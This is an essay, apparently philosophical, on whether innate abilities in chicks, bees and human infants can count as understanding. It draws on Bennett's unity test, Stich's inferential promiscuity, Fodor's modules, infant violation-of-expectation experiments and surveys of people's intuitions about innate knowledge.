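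The chicks raised with false evidence about hidden objects seem to fail this test. If they really could not revise their expectation, then on Helton's view it was not a belief. But this result concerns only one expectation in chicks a few days old. A creature could also be born with an expectation and drop it as soon as it met contrary evidence. We might expect evolution to fix expectations about things that never vary, such as the solidity of objects, and to leave others open to revision.

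*Expecting the Unexpected*, a 2024 study, reports that human infants can revise some of their expectations on evidence as subtle as an adult's surprise. Infants normally look longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one. In one experiment, this preference reversed when infants who had first watched an unsurprised adult then saw her look surprised. The effects were small, and when the surprised trials came first, the usual preference disappeared. The study does not show whether the revised expectations were innate.

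### New cases, and Bennett's test

Dennett thought that behaviour an animal repeats all the time reveals little intelligence, because instinct or training could explain it, and that new behaviour reveals more. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, partly agrees, but he warns against taking "new" to mean that the behaviour owes nothing to past experience. Such behaviour, he says, would have to be a hard-wired reflex occurring for the first time, and so would not be evidence of a high-level mind. He thinks we should be impressed instead by an animal that extends its experience to very different situations.

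I think a hard-wired ability need not be a reflex. An animal could inherit a general ability and apply it to a case that neither it nor its ancestors had met. The chicks that saw a screen slide over their object and carry it away went to the right place, though their jungle fowl ancestors would rarely, if ever, have seen a sliding screen.

Bennett's test for thoughts and wants does not depend on where an ability came from. If a single mechanism accounts for all the behaviour that we were explaining by thoughts and wants, he says, we should give up the thoughts and wants. One simple rule covers everything a thermostat set to 68 degrees does, since its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. We therefore don't need to say that it wants the room to be at 68 and closes its switch because it thinks this will warm the room. Bennett expects us to feel the same about a chameleon that catches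 flies with its tongue, if a simple link between the position of the fly and the movement of the tongue turned out to control the whole performance.

A predator may run, climb, dig or keep still to get its food, prompted by many different sights, sounds and smells. These episodes share no single kind of stimulus or movement, but each time the animal had evidence that what it did would get it food. Explaining its behaviour by thoughts and wants captures this pattern, which a description of nerves and muscles would miss, and allows predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett calls this the unity condition. He treats it as a matter of degree, so many animals will meet it only partly.

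People who propose ideas like this have to be careful about what counts as one kind of stimulus. An animal might seem to respond to many different signs that its neighbours are frightened, when in every case it detects the same smell. Donald Davidson also worried that, under such ideas, an animal could lose its thoughts because a scientist discovered the mechanism behind them. Bennett replies that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it.

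The test can also separate more understanding from less. A monkey that gives its leopard call may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it sometimes calls when all the others are plainly in the trees already, a wish to make them climb does not explain all its calls, and the more sophisticated explanation becomes worth considering.

The goose's egg-rolling probably fails Bennett's test. The lever-pressing of Dretske's rat probably fails too, even though the rat learned it, because it links one light to one movement. Beavers are a harder case, because a rule about noise may not cover everything they build.

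A creature could pass Bennett's test without understanding much. Imagine an animal with a thousand separate inherited reflexes, each of which happens to lead to food. No single mechanism covers them all, so the unity condition does not rule out thoughts about food, yet the animal works like a small version of Block's table of stored conversations. This does not refute Bennett, who says only that genuine thoughts must meet the condition. Testing the animal in new situations would show how little it understands, because it would have no reflexes for them.

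### Combining with other knowledge

Stephen Stich, who with Lockery criticised Dretske's account of the butterflies, had earlier asked what separates beliefs from the other states that guide us. One of his answers in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help us infer almost any other, given suitable additional beliefs. The states he calls subdoxastic, meaning "below belief", influence what we believe in only a few fixed ways.

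One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to make her pupils larger. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Something in their minds had registered the size of her pupils. But if one of them had noticed that her earlobes were larger too, he would not have concluded that several of her features had changed, because he had no belief about her pupils to combine with his belief about her earlobes.

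Grammar is another example. English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, and Stich supposes that they do this using stored rules. Say that one of those rules is R, and that a linguist believes that if R is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she uses R whenever she speaks. To conclude this, she would have to come to believe R in the ordinary way, for instance by reading about it.

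Stich's other requirement is that we normally have conscious access to our beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post with the same title as his paper, discusses cases that meet only one of the two requirements. Suppose the linguist can consciously judge that R is a rule but still isn't disposed to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. Most people would probably say that she believes R and is being obtuse. She may believe R, but she probably doesn't understand it very well.

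Stich also allows that states other than beliefs can take part in inferences. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that seeing involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can enter into inferences, so even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich accepts that there may be such inferences but rejects the claim that only beliefs take part in them. If he is right, the five-month-olds in the screen experiment could have inferred, without believing anything about the box, that the screen would stop.

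Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of closed-off systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that he listed nine features of what he called modules, including speed, a restricted subject matter and automatic operation. The most important is encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. They still look unequal after we have measured them, because the visual system cannot use the measurement. The rest of the mind also has limited access to the information inside a module. For example, we hear what a sentence means but are not aware of the steps by which we worked it out.

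Fodor also lists innateness among the nine features of modules. He thought the environment triggers modules rather than teaching them, which may be one reason people think of innate knowledge as sealed off. But a system needs only most of the nine features to count as a module, so a module can be innate or sealed off without being both. Stich himself says the states behind our judgments of grammar build up gradually as we acquire our language.

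Fodor's own views also separate innateness from modularity. He thought that only the systems for perception and language were modules, and that the reasoning we use to settle our beliefs was not. Yet he held that nearly all the concepts we reason with are innate, even "carburettor". If he was right, we use innate concepts in free-ranging reasoning every day. Even if his extreme nativism is wrong, it is coherent to hold that a concept can be innate and still be used in such reasoning.

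Evidence that innate expectations combine with other knowledge is harder to find. Adults combine their expectation that objects persist with almost anything else they know. Someone who left her keys in a drawer infers that they are still there, that she can lend the car to a friend and that the friend will need to know about the drawer. She may be relying on an innate expectation, or on a belief she formed later with its help. We have no evidence that five-month-olds combine the expectation with much else. The case for innate abilities is weaker on this mark than on the other three.

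### Finding an explanation

In practice, comprehension in Dennett's sense requires language. Infants cannot give reasons, but they might recognise one. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether infants can notice that an event conflicts with their expectations and then use later information to resolve the conflict.

Infants of about eleven months watched a toy truck or ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top they could see above the screen. When the experimenter lifted the screen, some of the 46 infants saw the toy resting against the near side of the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had gone through. She turned the wall round to show that it was solid, then gave each infant the toy and an unfamiliar one to play with for half a minute. Those who had seen the toy on the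 far side explored it for nearly four seconds longer than the new one, while the others showed no preference.

In the second experiment, 20 infants saw the impossible result, but the experimenter then turned the wall round to show a large hole in it. These infants did not prefer the toy that had seemed to go through. A third experiment repeated this with another 20 infants and found much the same, though the difference from the infants who saw a solid wall was only borderline significant. The longer the infants had looked at the wall with the hole, the more they turned to the new toy.

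So the infants seem to have been looking for an explanation, and to have stopped once they had one. Another possibility is that a wall with a hole was odd enough to make them forget about the truck, but Perez and Feigenson point out that infants looked at the solid wall for about as long as at the one with a hole. A better control would be a wall with a hole too small for the truck, which would be just as odd but would explain nothing. Earlier work by other researchers also gives some reason for caution, because twelve-month-olds used information they received before a surprising event but did not seem able to use it when it came afterwards.

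Infants show hints of something similar at a much younger age. In an experiment by Andréa Aguiar and Renée Baillargeon, an object went behind one arm of a U-shaped screen and came out from behind the other, without appearing in the low gap between them, where it should have been visible. Three-month-olds looked longer at this than at a version with a higher gap, but infants two weeks older did not. Baillargeon thinks the older infants assumed there were two objects, one behind each arm. When the older infants could see beforehand that there was only one object, they too looked longer. Perez and Feigenson are less sure that this counts as explaining, because an infant who automatically registers a second object may never have been puzzled.

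Nobody knows whether eleven-month-olds have learned to look for explanations or were born ready to do so. Explaining something in words takes learning, since we have to learn the words, but the knowledge we express in them need not be learned. Someone who says that a ball must be behind the sofa because balls don't vanish is giving a good reason, and she may have expected hidden objects to still exist since she was a few months old.

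### Is an innate ability a rigid one?

People who doubt that innate abilities can amount to understanding usually have rigid ones in mind. A rigid ability continues unchanged when something goes wrong, while a flexible one adjusts. Some innate abilities are rigid and others are flexible, and the same is true of learned abilities.

| | Rigid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | A greylag goose finishes rolling an egg that an experimenter has taken away | Young honeybees dance without ever having followed a dance, and give better directions with practice |
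| **Learned** | Adults' tendency to see the Müller-Lyer illusion depends partly on where they grew up, but measuring the lines does not remove it | Four-year-olds work out which object starts a machine, and use it alone although they have never seen it work alone |

Susceptibility to a visual illusion can be both learned and rigid, even though illusions seem like part of our biology. A study of many cultures in the 1960s found that adults in Western societies were more prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion than others, and that some groups, such as hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, were almost immune. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich argue that what people see during a critical stage of childhood explains the difference. The visual system may still be largely innate, with experience only adjusting it, just as the language a child hears determines which one she speaks. But the adjustment is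 learned, and adults cannot undo it by finding out that the lines are the same length. The honeybees' lasting error about distance suggests that insects, too, can learn some things only before a certain age.

An innate ability can adjust to circumstances without changing. The chicks that followed their hidden object when the screen moved adjusted to what they saw, using an expectation they had not learned from watching things disappear. That expectation was flexible about new cases but rigid about contrary evidence, so "flexible" covers at least two abilities, and a creature can have one without the other. A critic could say that the honeybees do not belong in the innate and flexible box, because they improve their accuracy by practising, so the flexible part of their dance is learned. If any change through experience counts as learning, then by definition no innate ability can be flexible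 in that sense.

Four examples are enough to show that an innate ability need not be rigid, but they don't show how often innate abilities are rigid. Innate abilities may well be rigid more often than learned ones. Counting the famous cases would not tell us whether they are, because many of those cases, like the wasp *Sphex*, became famous for looking rigid.

### Learning from a broken expectation

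An expectation that never changes can still help a creature learn. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested this with 110 eleven-month-olds. Some infants saw a toy appear to pass through a solid wall, or go behind a screen on the left and turn up behind one on the right. Others saw almost identical events with ordinary endings. All the infants had ten seconds to look at the result, so that none could learn more just by looking longer.

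The experimenter then spent twelve seconds showing the infants that the toy made a noise, such as a squeak. To test whether they had learned this, she moved the toy and a new one up and down together while the squeak played from a hidden place. Infants who had connected the squeak with the first toy should look at that toy more. Those who had seen it do something impossible did look at it more, but those who had seen an ordinary event showed no sign of learning.

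Stahl and Feigenson checked whether the infants were simply fascinated by the toy that had seemed to do something impossible. They played another group a sound that the toy had never made, and these infants did not look at the toy significantly more. A further ten infants saw the impossible event, and the experimenter then taught them about a different toy. These infants did not learn the new toy's sound, so the surprise had not made them more alert to everything.

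In the last experiment, 40 infants could play with the toys. Infants who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy from that event. They tended to bang a toy that had gone through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float in mid-air, which Stahl and Feigenson compare to testing hypotheses. The result is striking, but each group had only ten infants, and the tendency to drop the floating toy narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Perez and Feigenson acknowledge that the infants may also have been trying to make the toy repeat what it had done.

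Perez and Feigenson's first experiment repeated the finding that infants prefer to explore a toy that has done something impossible. In *Violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning*, Cao, Smith-Flores and colleagues (2025) found that violated expectations about people, like those about objects, improve infants' learning. Feigenson worked on both of these studies and on the original one. Researchers elsewhere have found that thirteen-month-olds explore a box more after an apparently random handful from it turns out to be improbable. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists still disagree about whether distinctive visual features alone could make infants look longer at impossible events. That explanation works less well for infants who bang one toy and drop another.

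Stahl and Feigenson conclude that core knowledge drives learning rather than being an alternative to it. An infant cannot learn about everything around her, and a broken expectation helps her choose where to look. This works whether or not the expectation is innate. *The violation of expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) lists linguistic expectations among those tested in the first three years of life, and children can hardly be born with expectations about the particular language they will hear. But innate expectations would have the advantage of being there from the start, before the child has learned any that could be broken.

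The infants kept the idea that walls stop trucks. They studied the truck, and when they saw the hole they apparently accepted that this wall was different. That was sensible, because one odd event is far more likely to come from an odd truck or wall than from a mistake about solid objects in general. Helton's requirement therefore needs careful handling, since a creature that sticks to a general expectation may be ignoring the evidence or using it to revise something else. As far as anyone could tell, the chicks ignored the evidence, while the infants seem to have used it to revise their view of the particular wall.

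### Why learned abilities seem more like understanding

If innate abilities can have most of these marks, we need to explain why learned ones seem so much more like understanding. Perhaps people are reluctant to believe that any kind of thinking is innate.

Wang and Feigenson (2019), in *Is Empiricism Innate?*, asked 101 American adults to guess when a child would first have abilities such as telling ten things from five or expecting a hidden object still to exist, and to explain how she got them. Learning or teaching accounted for 77 per cent of the classifiable explanations, compared with 3 per cent of those for seeing and hearing. The figure was 80 per cent among Hindu adults in India, whose belief in reincarnation might have made them more open to inborn knowledge. It was 64 per cent among 400 American academics, and 59 per cent even among those who studied the mind. Among children of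 about six or seven it was 92 per cent, although the experimenters had to prompt them for more than half of their answers.

In another experiment, about a hundred adults judged whether newborn humans had eight such abilities, and about a hundred others judged whether newborn animals had them. The animals included chickens that expect hidden objects to persist and fish that can tell larger numbers from smaller ones. On average, people said the ability was present at birth in 37 per cent of the human cases and 67 per cent of the animal ones.

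Berent, Platt and Sandoboe (2019), in *People's Intuitions About Innateness*, examined what triggers this reluctance. One group of 20 people sorted 80 human traits into thinking, emotion and action. Another group rated how likely a person on a desert island was to show each trait without learning it from others. The more people classed a trait as thinking, the less likely the second group thought it was to appear without such learning, with a correlation of −0.68 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

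The participants may not have known about research on infants, so Berent and colleagues described traits of birds and imaginary aliens and told people that every trait was inborn. People still rated the traits that involved knowledge as less likely to develop in isolation, but the gap was small. For birds, the averages on a seven-point scale were 5.7 for knowledge and 6.1 for movement. Most people evidently can accept innate knowledge when told about it, though a little reluctantly.

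Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, compared Japan with the United States. In both countries, 77 per cent of the explanations appealed to learning. This similarity was somewhat unexpected, because earlier research suggested that people in Japan and China credit success to effort more than Americans do. Japanese adults said that the abilities were present at birth in 36 per cent of the human cases and 63 per cent of the animal ones, almost the same as the Americans in 2019.

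Wording mattered in Japan, however. When the questions described what a child does, such as reaching for nearby things, and left out words like "think" and "tell", explanations that appealed to learning fell to 48 per cent. This fits Berent's finding that people resist calling an ability innate when it sounds like thinking, though Meng and colleagues suspect that people may just have been explaining how a child becomes able to perform the action. Japanese adults who believed more strongly in the power of learning also appealed to it more often, but being a parent made no detectable difference.

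Berent and colleagues suggest that knowledge seems impossible to inherit because we tend to think of the mind as immaterial and of inheritance as passing on something material. These experiments did not test that hypothesis. Wang and Feigenson mention simpler possible explanations, for example that people notice how much time and effort we spend on teaching children.

These studies do not show that the abilities are innate. The researchers compared people's guesses with published work on infants, and some of that work has not held up. For example, the American and Japanese surveys included a preference for those who help others, which a large group of laboratories has since failed to find in infants. When Berent and colleagues described the original kind of experiment to 20 people, only 4 thought that newborns would prefer the helper, and those who said no may well have been right.

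The findings don't show that an innate ability can amount to understanding, since people can be biased towards a true belief. But they do weaken arguments like "a chick obviously can't understand where its object has gone, because it was born expecting objects to persist." Someone who says this may be relying on the feeling that thinking has to be learned. If people have that feeling even about aliens whose knowledge they know to be inborn, the feeling is poor evidence about chicks.

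Neither group of researchers asked about understanding directly. If two animals behaved in exactly the same way, including their mistakes and how they corrected them, but one was born with the ability and the other learned it, people who credited only the learner with understanding would be judging by origin alone.

There is also a reasonable case for favouring learned abilities. Someone who has learned something has already changed in response to experience, which is one of the things understanding requires. An innate ability doesn't show that its owner can do this. This gives us reason to expect more from the learner before we test either of them, but a test can overturn that expectation. Dretske's rat has also learned from experience, and it may understand very little.
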